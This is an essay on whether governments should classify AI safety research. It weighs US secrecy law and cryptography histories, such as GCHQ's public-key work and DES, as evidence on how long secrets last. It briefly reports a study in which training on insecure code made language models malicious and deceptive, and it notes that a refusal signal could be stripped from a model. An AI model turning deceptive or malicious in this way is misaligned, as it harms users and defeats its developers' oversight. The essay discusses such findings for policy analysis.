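# What classifying AI safety research would cost in duplicated and lost knowledge

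## What it means to classify research, and what is proposed for AI

When a government classifies information, it legally restricts access to people it has cleared and penalizes disclosure. Governments have long classified military plans, codes and nuclear weapons information, and some writers on artificial intelligence now want them to classify AI research. Part of that research is about safety, which includes how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, how the systems work inside, and what harm they could do. Some safety findings would also help people who want to cause harm. Classifying these findings could keep them from such people for a time, but would also keep them from most of the researchers who could check them, build on them, or avoid repeating the work.

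In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training language models (AI systems that produce text and computer code) to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the result as an example of how poorly anyone understands the side effects of training. A developer who knows about it can screen training data for insecure code and test models for malice and deception before release, but someone who wants a malicious model also learns one way to make it.

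Betley and colleagues published their finding. If a company had found the effect first, in a model it was about to sell, it would have had to decide whether to tell only its own staff, rival developers, a government office, or everyone. Publishing seems the easy answer here, because anyone who wants a malicious model can simply train one on malicious examples, but the decision is harder for other findings.

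### The findings, and what secrecy does to them

The insecure-code result belongs to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal workings. If a laboratory found the internal signal that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, its engineers could strengthen the signal, but anyone with a copy of the model could delete it. A dangerous-capability finding shows that a model can do something harmful, such as break into a common type of server without human help. The people who run those servers need to know this quickly, but attackers would also want to know it.

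Four quantities matter when someone proposes to hide a finding like these:

- **Delay** is how much later follow-on research (work that builds on the finding) arrives because of the secrecy.
- **Duplicated work** is effort that people spend finding what someone else already knew and could have shared.
- **Lost knowledge** is knowledge that no one can use any longer, because the records, people or skills are gone.
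- **Containment** is the time for which secrecy keeps a dangerous finding from people who would misuse it.

Classifying research can contain a finding, but it also causes delay, duplicated work and lost knowledge. These effects are linked through independent rediscovery, in which a second group finds a result without knowing that another group has it. Rediscovery duplicates work if the second group is friendly and ends containment if it is hostile. Hiding a finding therefore does little good if any competent team would reach it within months. Hiding one that took years of luck and skill may do a lot of good, but every friendly team that has to find it again must also do a lot of extra work.

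### Four legal instruments

American law has four main ways of keeping research secret. They differ mostly in whose research they reach.

*Executive Order 13526*, issued by the Obama administration in 2009, governs ordinary classification. An authorised official can mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage, respectively, to national security. The official must be able to describe the damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters that bear on national security. Classification usually lasts ten years, and the official can extend it to 25, with exceptions for information such as the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Basic research with no clear relation to national security cannot be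 classified.

For AI, the most important limit is ownership. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so it doesn't cover an alarming discovery that a company makes with its own money and computers. It may well cover a company's work under a federal contract or grant. If the company's researchers believe a result of that work needs classifying, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

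The born-secret rule has no such limit. It classifies certain nuclear weapons information from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The House Committee on Government Operations traced the rule's history in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have let basic science circulate freely and allowed restrictions only on technical information about how to apply it. After news of Soviet espionage broke in the first weeks of 1946, McMahon's committee gave up on separating the basic from the technical. It wrote a single category, Restricted Data, for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. Everything in the category stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release it.

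Congress revised the Act in 1954, mainly so that private companies could see some of this data and build reactors. The category of Restricted Data survived nearly intact. The maximum penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation was death or life imprisonment, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. The press lawyer James Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* how odd this was, since the government did not need to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. Even a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own may not disclose it.

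Secrecy orders also apply to private work, but only through the patent office. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 set up the procedure, now in the U.S. Code chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The Commissioner of Patents shows worrying applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head thinks disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed any number of times. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but an inventor who publishes anyway can lose the rights to the invention.

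The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,792 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2018. Few inventors fight them. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), expects about five petitions a year to lift an order. Some orders, including 21 in fiscal 2013, fall on private inventors who never had government support. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no case in which one of these inventors had challenged an order in court on free-speech grounds. Secrecy orders would miss much AI safety research, though, because they cover only what somebody tries to patent, and researchers can post papers online without seeking a patent.

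Export controls forbid sending listed goods and technical data abroad without a licence. In the 1990s, the American list of munitions included encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, argued that the licensing rules stopped him from teaching it or publishing it in journals and online discussions. A federal district court agreed that the program was a form of speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher note that export rules already restrict some AI technology. They add that the Atomic Energy Act, unlike those rules, also applies to academic researchers.

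Unlike classification, withholding by a company or a researcher has no legal force over outsiders. A company can bind its employees by contract, and scientists can agree not to publish, as Leo Szilard and other physicists did over fission before any government required it. Neither can stop someone else from finding the same result and publishing it. Withholding is also easy to undo. A laboratory that has kept quiet about a dangerous training method can later decide to tell a competitor. If the government has classified the method, telling the competitor is a crime unless its staff hold clearances.

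### The case for locking research down

The best-known argument for much stricter secrecy is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wants laboratories to protect both model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) and what he calls algorithmic secrets (the technical breakthroughs needed to build the next model). He estimates that stealing the secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

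He thinks this is feasible because only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of a given breakthrough. The laboratory can vet and watch those people, and compartmentalise the work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. In the full version of the proposal, research staff would work in sealed government-style facilities, hold security clearances and have much less freedom to leave.

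Aschenbrenner argues for secrecy partly because he thinks protecting the United States' lead would give people time to do safety research. If the country is one to two years ahead when AI systems begin to speed up AI research, it can stop for, say, six extra months of alignment work and still be ahead. If its lead is only one to two months, a rival would overtake it during the pause.

Aschenbrenner argues that the slowdown these measures would cause at the laboratories is a problem for a single company but not for the country. A firm that loses 10% of its speed falls behind its competitors, but if every American firm slows by the same amount, the country keeps 90% of its pace as an advantage over China. In his view, it would have no advantage without security because everything would leak. He also expects a crackdown eventually, and thinks a sudden one would hurt more than a gradual one.

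The argument is reasonably structured, but he measures neither number. The 10% is an illustration, and the claim that openness leaves no advantage holds only if a rival can use what it steals as fast as the people who invented it. The true figure could be well above 10% because of staffing alone. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some counts nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. But Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to secure model weights, told the magazine that the strictest measures would apply only to the small groups working directly with the most sensitive components.

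Mark and Scher consider how to make research secrecy legally enforceable, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model. Congress would give certain agencies the power to classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government, and scientists could publish their findings once the government had declassified them. They write that if chips are the fissile material of the future, then algorithmic advances are the nuclear science. They do not specifically endorse making this a priority, though their summary calls the policy sound.

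Mark and Scher's evidence that such a regime can work is the record since 1945. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group obtaining one. They allow that secrecy's contribution may be indirect, and it is hard to know how much it helped, since a bomb also needs materials that are very hard to get. AI research needs nothing so scarce, as they concede, and they conclude that policing AI secrets would be close to impossible without a robust scheme.

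The scheme targets discoveries that advance the building of models, and some safety findings do that too. Its effect on safety research therefore depends on where officials draw the line. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully is an alignment result, but it also improves the product. McMahon's committee faced a similar problem in 1946 and classified both sides of the line.

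### The test in court

No agency has the authority to run such a scheme, so Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a statute. They also want Congress to exempt the agency from the normal steps for making a rule, which can include 90 days of White House review, another 30 to 60 for public comment and 90 more for the final text. The larger obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. A government ban on publishing such research would be a classic prior restraint, a prohibition on speech before anyone has spoken. Courts presume these are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people.

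One court has found that information under the born-secret rule met that test. In early 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that it made no difference if some of the article was Morland's original work. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get its bomb sooner. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and he took this as a sign that the knowledge was harder to get than the magazine claimed. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war, so he stopped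 it.

Judge Warren accepted that other countries might get the bomb eventually, but argued that time itself can matter. That argument depended on containing the information, which in this case lasted about six months. Others published it in September 1979, and the government gave up. The magazine ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The lawsuit may even have made things worse. The Secretary of Defense had sworn in an affidavit that Morland's account was broadly correct, and the House Committee on Government Operations wondered why officials had dropped their usual policy of not commenting and authenticated the article by trying to suppress it.

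No higher court reviewed the ruling. Mark and Scher expect the government to have more trouble meeting the test for AI research than for Morland's article, because in 1979 it had direct evidence of what the bomb could do. Writing in September 2025, they saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI and found no clear precedent for restraining speech over a speculative risk, even an existential one. On that reasoning, the government would probably have the best chance of meeting the standard with a dangerous-capability finding, since a demonstration that a model can break into hospital computers is itself evidence of harm. A judge would have to accept a long series of guesses about how someone might later use a paper on how models represent facts internally in order to suppress it.

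### The case for openness

Opponents of classification argue that safety research is cumulative, so each group needs earlier groups' results, including their failures. They also argue that outsiders catch errors that insiders miss, partly because outsiders have no stake in the answer. Neither idea is specific to AI. During the debate over the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Enrico Fermi warned that the United States would lose its scientific lead if it controlled research. The 1954 Act, despite its penalties, encourages the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" as essential to scientific progress. The Senate committee behind the 1946 Act doubted that secrecy would last, reporting that these were secrets of nature and that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over."

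Aschenbrenner's case depends on the United States benefiting from a rival's ignorance. That is plausible for a recipe that makes models more powerful, but much less so for a safety finding like the insecure-code result. If a Chinese laboratory or a small company in Ohio is about to train a model that turns malicious, everyone is better off if its engineers know how that happens.

The argument is weakest for dangerous capabilities. Wider readership does not make a working method of attack safer, and the owners of vulnerable systems may need weeks to repair them. Even people who favour open research often accept a short delay in publication here. They disagree with advocates of classification about how long the delay should last and whether a company or a government should decide when it ends.

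## Cryptography found in secret and found again in public

How long a finding stays secret depends on how soon someone else discovers it. In cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, government agencies and universities have worked on much the same mathematics since the 1970s. The agencies have released a few of their internal papers, so we can sometimes date both the secret discovery and the public one.

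### Public-key encryption

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, a secret setting for scrambling and unscrambling messages. Armed forces needed vast quantities of keys, and managing them was slow and expensive. James Ellis worked on the problem at CESG, the part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ that made codes for the government. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, that everyone, including himself, had thought it obvious that secure communication needed some secret shared in advance.

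A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. Its author suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add random noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver knew what he had added and could subtract it. This worked without a shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and one night in bed he proved that they could in principle. His proof used three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper was free to own:

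- The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table, and openly sends the sender the result.
- The sender uses that result and the second table to encrypt the message.
- The recipient decrypts it with the third table and the secret number.

Ellis circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. Clifford Cocks writes in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008) that nobody could build such tables, and that several studies by mathematicians and engineers over the next three years produced nothing useful. Cocks solved the problem. He had recently left a doctorate in number theory and had been at GCHQ for about six weeks when a colleague described it to him. He told the mathematics magazine Chalkdust (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*) that he wanted a function easy to compute and hard to undo, thought of multiplying primes, and had the basis of a method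 overnight.

Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, set the method out in about a page. With tiny primes, it works like this:

1. The recipient picks two primes, 7 and 11, and keeps them secret. She openly sends the sender their product, 77.
2. The sender's message is the number 74. He raises it to the power 77 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 77. Repeated squaring makes this easy: 74² leaves 9, 74⁴ leaves 4, 74⁸ leaves 16, and three more squarings show that 74⁶⁴ leaves 4. Since 77 = 64 + 8 + 4 + 1, he multiplies 4 × 16 × 4 × 74, which leaves 2. He sends the 2.
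3. The recipient uses her primes to find two secret exponents. The first is 3, because 7 × 3 leaves 1 when divided by 10 (one less than 11). The second is 5, because 11 × 5 leaves 1 when divided by 6 (one less than 7).
4. She computes 2³ = 8, and 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 4 when divided by 7. Only one number below 77 leaves 8 when divided by 11 and 4 when divided by 7, and that is 74.

An eavesdropper sees the 77 and the 2, but needs the primes to find the exponents. Anyone can factor 77, but for large primes, Cocks estimated that the recipient's work would grow roughly as the square or cube of the number of digits in the product, while the eavesdropper's would grow as the fourth root of the product. For a 200-digit product, the eavesdropper would need about 10⁵⁰ steps.

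Two months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson produced a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). It works like a box with two padlocks, where the sender locks the message, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. By the autumn of 1974 Williamson had a simpler method that lets two people agree on a key in public. Suppose both know the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. The first then raises 5 to the power 3, and the second raises 8 to the power 4. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so the two people now share a number that neither of them sent.

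In June 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, presented the idea of public-key encryption at a computer conference, but they had no practical way to do it. Ellis remarked that they were where he had started in 1969. In July he wrote in a classified paper that they had little idea how to go further, according to *Non-Secret Encryption*, Patrick Bomgardner's history for the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. A month later they had found the same key exchange as Williamson, and they published it that November in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Ralph Merkle independently found another way to choose a key over an open channel, which he described in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT wrote up essentially the same method as Cocks, now known as RSA after their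 initials.

| Finding | At GCHQ | In public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption by multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Autumn 1974 | November 1976 | About 2 years |

GCHQ took nearly four years to get from the idea to the method based on primes, while the open researchers took ten months. Cocks found the method in one night, so the problem was probably not very hard for a number theorist who heard it in the right form. GCHQ was slow because few such people heard it. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the argument that secrecy slows research by limiting who works on a problem.

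GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997, two decades after the mathematics had become public. An NSA official had already written a memo in October 1976 with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret." In 1982, Diffie travelled to Cheltenham to ask Ellis how he had come to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis, who had already denied being a cryptographer, said he couldn't discuss such matters. According to *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists*, in the trade publication LinuxSecurity, GCHQ kept the work secret to hide how closely it worked with the NSA. The immediate reason for disclosing it was that Cocks was about to give a public talk on a newer idea, and GCHQ expected people to ask about his earlier work. Ellis died a few weeks before the announcement.

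### Why GCHQ did not develop digital signatures

A digital signature proves that a message came from a particular person. In the worked example above, only someone who knows the primes 7 and 11 can turn 2 into 74, but anyone can check the result by raising 74 to the power 77, dividing by 77 and confirming that the remainder is 2. The recipient can therefore sign a document whose number is 2 by publishing 74 next to it. GCHQ had all the mathematics it needed for digital signatures in November 1973, but Cocks's note does not mention this use.

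One explanation is that GCHQ had no need for signatures. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) that an army is a fixed hierarchy in which units get their keys through the chain of command, trust their superiors, and seldom deal with strangers. Diffie and Hellman started with the problem of businesses, which deal with strangers all the time, and were already looking for an equivalent of the written signature.

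Cost mattered too. Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, and Cocks says GCHQ seriously considered building the system and rightly decided it was too expensive. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key. But he thought special hardware could quite easily reach telegraph speed, so the engineering case against building the system was perhaps less clear than Cocks remembers.

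Lack of need can't be the whole explanation. Ellis had set out to solve key management, so Schneier goes too far when he says the British did not see the method as a solution to it. Cocks says GCHQ was also worried about authentication, since a sender who receives the number 77 over an open line can't tell whether it came from the recipient or an impostor. GCHQ already had the mathematics to solve this problem, but according to Cocks, it was Diffie and Hellman's first paper that showed Ellis a solution.

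Williamson's paper gives some idea of what working in a closed group was like. He wrote it nearly two years after having the idea, partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory. He had no proof that the method was secure, hoped that someone who knew more number theory could choose suitable values, and regretted that he could not follow new work on computational complexity. In *Going to war over prime numbers*, the journalist Duncan Campbell (1999) points out that an academic could have asked the best people in the world for help. The academics had no proof of security either, but they published anyway, and years of failed attacks gave people confidence in the methods.

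Campbell's best evidence that secrecy did harm concerns arms control. A leading American designer of treaty verification systems told him that he first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and started work on them immediately. By 1986, American monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan were using RSA. Campbell also quotes Schneier, who asks whether the British may have delayed the end of the Cold War by keeping the idea to themselves, which seems far-fetched. GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with its allies but had no digital signature method to share. Publishing in 1973 could have brought RSA forward by about three and a half years, and its use by perhaps less. Even after RSA was published, experimental hardware appeared only around 1980 and commercial products around 1985.

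Secrecy and lack of need therefore probably both held the idea back. GCHQ had little reason to develop it for use between strangers, and secrecy kept it from the banks and treaty engineers who had a reason to.

The benefit of secrecy was modest. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that public-key methods would make foreign messages harder to read, and that the agency would lose its technical advantage as the world learned more. Secrecy had delayed this by a few years. Bomgardner, who had no reason to play down the damage, writes that the NSA continued to do its job successfully after the methods became public.

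### Differential cryptanalysis and the DES cipher

In the 1970s IBM discovered a way to attack ciphers, and the American government had more success in keeping this one secret. A banking customer had asked IBM to encrypt the data passing between its cash machines and a central computer. The cipher IBM developed around 1974 became a national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons behind its design.

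DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds. In each round it mixes half of the bits with part of the key and passes them through eight look-up tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The S-boxes provide most of the message's protection. Without them, every output bit would be a simple sum of input bits, and an attacker could recover the key with elementary algebra.

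In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the target's machine encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same. For example, 0110 and 0101 differ in their last two bits. Mixing in the key 1011 turns them into 1101 and 1110, which also differ in their last two bits. The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key.

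The S-boxes change the difference, but some results are more likely than others. When two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences can occur, and one of them occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. The attacker picks a likely chain of differences through the rounds and tries many pairs of messages. A pair that produces the expected difference at the end probably followed the chain, which reveals information about the key.

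Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) how the team designed DES to resist this. They chose S-boxes in which no input difference could produce the same output difference for more than eight of the 32 pairs, and arranged the wiring so that a difference would spread to many S-boxes. The best remaining chain had about a 1 in 234 chance of holding for each two rounds. An attacker who needs it to hold for twelve rounds needs six successes in a row, which happens about once in 160 trillion attempts. Biham and Shamir later estimated that they would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the target's own machine.

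IBM knew about the attack by 1974 and published nothing about it. Coppersmith writes that after discussions with the NSA, the concern was that explaining the design would reveal the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and weaken America's advantage over other countries. The journalist Steven Levy says the NSA asked IBM to keep the attack secret, and the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* repeats his account.

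Outsiders took about fourteen years to begin rediscovering differential cryptanalysis. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher by the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the technique that year. At a 1989 meeting Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed.

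The attack therefore stayed secret for sixteen years, even though the defence against it was published. In 1976 Hellman, Merkle and others worked out several of the S-box rules by studying the published tables, but nobody is known to have deduced from them what the rules were for. DES users got the protection without having to know about the attack. But the secrecy reduced their trust, because many people suspected that the government was hiding a deliberate weakness. Coppersmith wrote his account partly to dispel that suspicion.

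The secrecy did more harm to people who used other ciphers. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, say that the many similar ciphers developed after DES relied on ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification. Murphy needed only twenty chosen messages to break the four-round version of NTT's cipher, FEAL. Comparing it with DES is unfair, since DES has sixteen rounds and is much harder to break, but a designer who knew about differential attacks would probably not have offered such a weak cipher, and NTT had no way to learn about them from IBM's work.

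Whether this counts as a harm depends on whose messages we care about. The NSA may have been glad that foreigners were designing ciphers it could break, and may have read valuable messages as a result. Coppersmith doesn't say whether it did. We can see the damage to public cryptography but not any intelligence benefit, so we can't tell from this case whether the secrecy was worthwhile.

It does show that someone can distribute a fix while hiding the problem it solves. An AI company that discovered the insecure-code effect could likewise protect its own customers and say nothing, while other developers kept training models on insecure code.

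DES is also a rare chance to see how well a closed review worked. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, an attack related to differential cryptanalysis. As Schneier explains in *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis*, both attacks use statistics to work out the key from a large amount of text and its encrypted form. Matsui's method looks for simple equations between sums of bits that are true slightly more or less than half the time. It needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't have to choose the messages.

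IBM had partly guarded against this with a rule that no single output bit of an S-box should be close to a simple sum of input bits. Coppersmith says a stronger rule that also covered combinations of output bits would have given better protection, but as far as he can recall, the team did not use it. He still considered the new attack impractical, and harder than trying every key.

The closed review therefore did extremely well against an attack the reviewers knew about and less well against a related one, linear cryptanalysis. The NSA's advisers may have missed linear cryptanalysis too, or may have known about it and kept quiet. Open researchers found it within a few years of learning about differential cryptanalysis, so they might have found it in the 1980s if IBM had published the differential attack in 1977. If so, the secrecy delayed research that would have helped later designers, including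 any who worked in secret without access to the NSA's knowledge.

### Soliloquy, an abandoned quantum-resistant scheme

A large quantum computer could break RSA and key exchange, so cryptographers have been looking for replacements. CESG designed one, called Soliloquy, in 2007. Its researchers believed for several years that the scheme would resist quantum computers, but between 2010 and 2013 they developed an attack on it. *SOLILOQUY*, by Campbell, Groves and Shepherd, reports that the researchers abandoned the scheme in early 2013. They described the scheme and the attack publicly in October 2014.

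Soliloquy's private key is a small number in an extended number system, and its public key describes all the multiples of that number. This would be useless with ordinary whole numbers, because anyone who sees the multiples of 6 can tell that they come from 6. In richer systems, many different numbers have the same multiples. For example, among the numbers of the form *a* + *b*√2, where *a* and *b* are whole, 3 + √2 and 31 + 22√2 have the same multiples, because the second is the first times 7 + 5√2, whose reciprocal is also in the system. Infinitely many other numbers have these multiples too, and most of them are enormous. An attacker has to find the small one that the key's owner knows, in a system where each number has far more than two components.

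The attack has two stages. A quantum computer first finds any number with the right multiples, which will normally be far too large to use as a key. An ordinary computer then shrinks it. Shrinking is usually very hard because taking logarithms turns it into the problem of finding the nearest point on a grid with a great many dimensions, and the best general methods take exponential time. But for the cyclotomic number systems used in Soliloquy, a textbook formula gives a good set of steps for moving around the grid, and simple rounding then finds the right point.

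Open researchers had meanwhile built nearly the same thing. In 2010 Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren published a scheme for computing on encrypted data whose keys had the same structure as those in GCHQ's scheme. Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit over encryption exports came up earlier, wrote in *Soliloquy* (2015), an online discussion, that he could find no relevant difference between the two. A well-known construction from 2013 relied on the same problem. GCHQ could have warned the researchers who designed that construction, and those who extended it in 2014, that the problem was weak. It disclosed the attack more than a year after abandoning its own scheme, so some of their work relied on a problem that GCHQ had already rejected.

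It's hard to say how soon outsiders would have found the attack themselves, even though the insight they were missing was small. Bernstein's *A subfield-logarithm attack against ideal lattices*, published in February 2014 and based on an idea he had in 2012, described the same two stages but used a much slower method for the second. Chris Peikert, a specialist in this kind of cryptography, replied to Bernstein in 2015 that several experts, himself included, had considered the shrinking technique and dropped it. For years, nearly all of them had failed to see how much it mattered that a small key was guaranteed to exist.

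GCHQ's disclosure was so brief that outsiders almost missed the point. When Bernstein first saw the slides, he read the crucial step as a silly assumption that skipped the hard part. The mathematician Oded Regev later pointed out to him that GCHQ had a plausible way to do the hard part. Most of the experts Peikert talked to were also sceptical at first, but he and his colleagues confirmed the attack with some help from its authors. A declassified AI safety result may raise the same problem, because a summary is little use to other researchers if the people who understand the details can't explain them.

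Once the details were public, the work moved quickly. In *Recovering Short Generators of Principal Ideals in Cyclotomic Rings* (2016), Cramer, Ducas and colleagues proved that the second stage works for a broad class of keys. They found GCHQ's explanation insufficient because it pointed to the small size of the key and ignored the shape of the grid. They also extended the method to find fairly short numbers in related problems where a small key isn't guaranteed to exist. According to *Recovering short generators via negative moments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2024), Cramer, Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski then extended the method to a still wider family.

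Other researchers looked for attacks that didn't need a quantum computer. *A fast algorithm for finding a short generator of a principal ideal* (2015) gave a faster conventional attack on the same family of schemes, though it was still slow for large keys. *Short generators without quantum computers* (2017) examined the same problem in a different family of number systems to find out whether cyclotomic ones were especially weak.

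This follow-on research also helped defenders by showing which schemes were safe to keep. Cramer and colleagues found that their attacks did not seem to threaten the main problems behind quantum-resistant encryption. Peikert advised trusting schemes that come with a proof that breaking them is at least as hard as solving the hardest cases of a well-studied problem. Soliloquy had no such proof. Researchers are still discussing how far the attacks reach. *Module Lattice Security (Part I)*, from April 2026, says they do not compromise the current standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. A month later, *Module Lattice Security (Part IV)* claimed to extend the attacks to the encryption standard. That claim is still open, but outsiders can test it.

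Soliloquy is also the clearest case here of secrecy with little benefit. GCHQ had no scheme in use to protect, and the attack posed no immediate danger to anyone because it needs a large quantum computer. Campbell and colleagues themselves ended by calling for "a thorough and independent assessment" of new quantum-resistant schemes.

### Which secrets we hear about

Agencies choose which secrets to reveal, so the average of these intervals, a few years, is not a reliable estimate of how long secrets last. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal their work only once it is clear that secrecy has no further benefit. He also promised that his history would mention only techniques that were already public, so it can't include any GCHQ discovery that outsiders had failed to make.

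The known cases probably exaggerate how fast outsiders rediscover secret work, which makes secrecy look less effective than it is. Suppose an agency makes 100 discoveries, and outsiders find 20 of them within five years but don't find the other 80 for decades. If the agency releases only the 20, a historian will conclude that secrets last less than five years, although most last far longer. This bias affects Soliloquy less, because GCHQ released the attack before outsiders had worked out all of it, but GCHQ could do so only because it had given up on the scheme.

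The records are also incomplete. GCHQ put its papers online in the late 1990s but would not supply the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that historians needed them to check that nobody had improved the text or the dates. Diffie and other experts accept the substance of the British claim, but nobody has substantiated a former NSA director's claim that his agency had public-key methods in the early 1970s.

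Discoveries in cryptography are also unusually easy to repeat. Cocks worked out his method in his head at home, and Diffie and Hellman needed no laboratory. AI systems have made the search easier still, and in 2026 they found new weaknesses in cryptography. Some AI safety findings are also easy to repeat. Anyone with access to a suitable model and a collection of insecure programs can look for the effect that Betley and colleagues found. But a behaviour that appears only in the largest models could stay hidden for much longer, because very few organisations can afford to train them.

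## Fission, fusion and telescope optics under secrecy

Fission, fusion and telescope optics only partly support the idea that secrets last longer in fields that need special materials or equipment, where outsiders can know what to do and still be unable to do it. Clifford Cocks needed no equipment to work out his cipher, but physicists need tons of very pure material to build a reactor, and astronomers need lasers and flexible mirrors to cancel the blur of the atmosphere.

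### Szilard's campaign to keep fission quiet

In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms. Leo Szilard started looking for such a reaction in 1933, and feared from the start that it would lead to bombs. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

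In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released more than one new neutron. He suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to withhold such results, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had given up. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

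Only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per split, the figure that mattered, so Szilard thought there was still something to protect. The Columbia physicists asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a full scheme in which physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed to support it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along.

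The French refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also needed to publish first to raise money for work on nuclear power. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had found the same neutrons, so the French thought the secret was already out. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). In response, physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries started official research programmes.

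Weart thinks the scheme very nearly succeeded. That may be generous, since a pact among four countries couldn't stop a German laboratory from counting the neutrons itself. But the experiment was difficult, so the pact might have gained some months.

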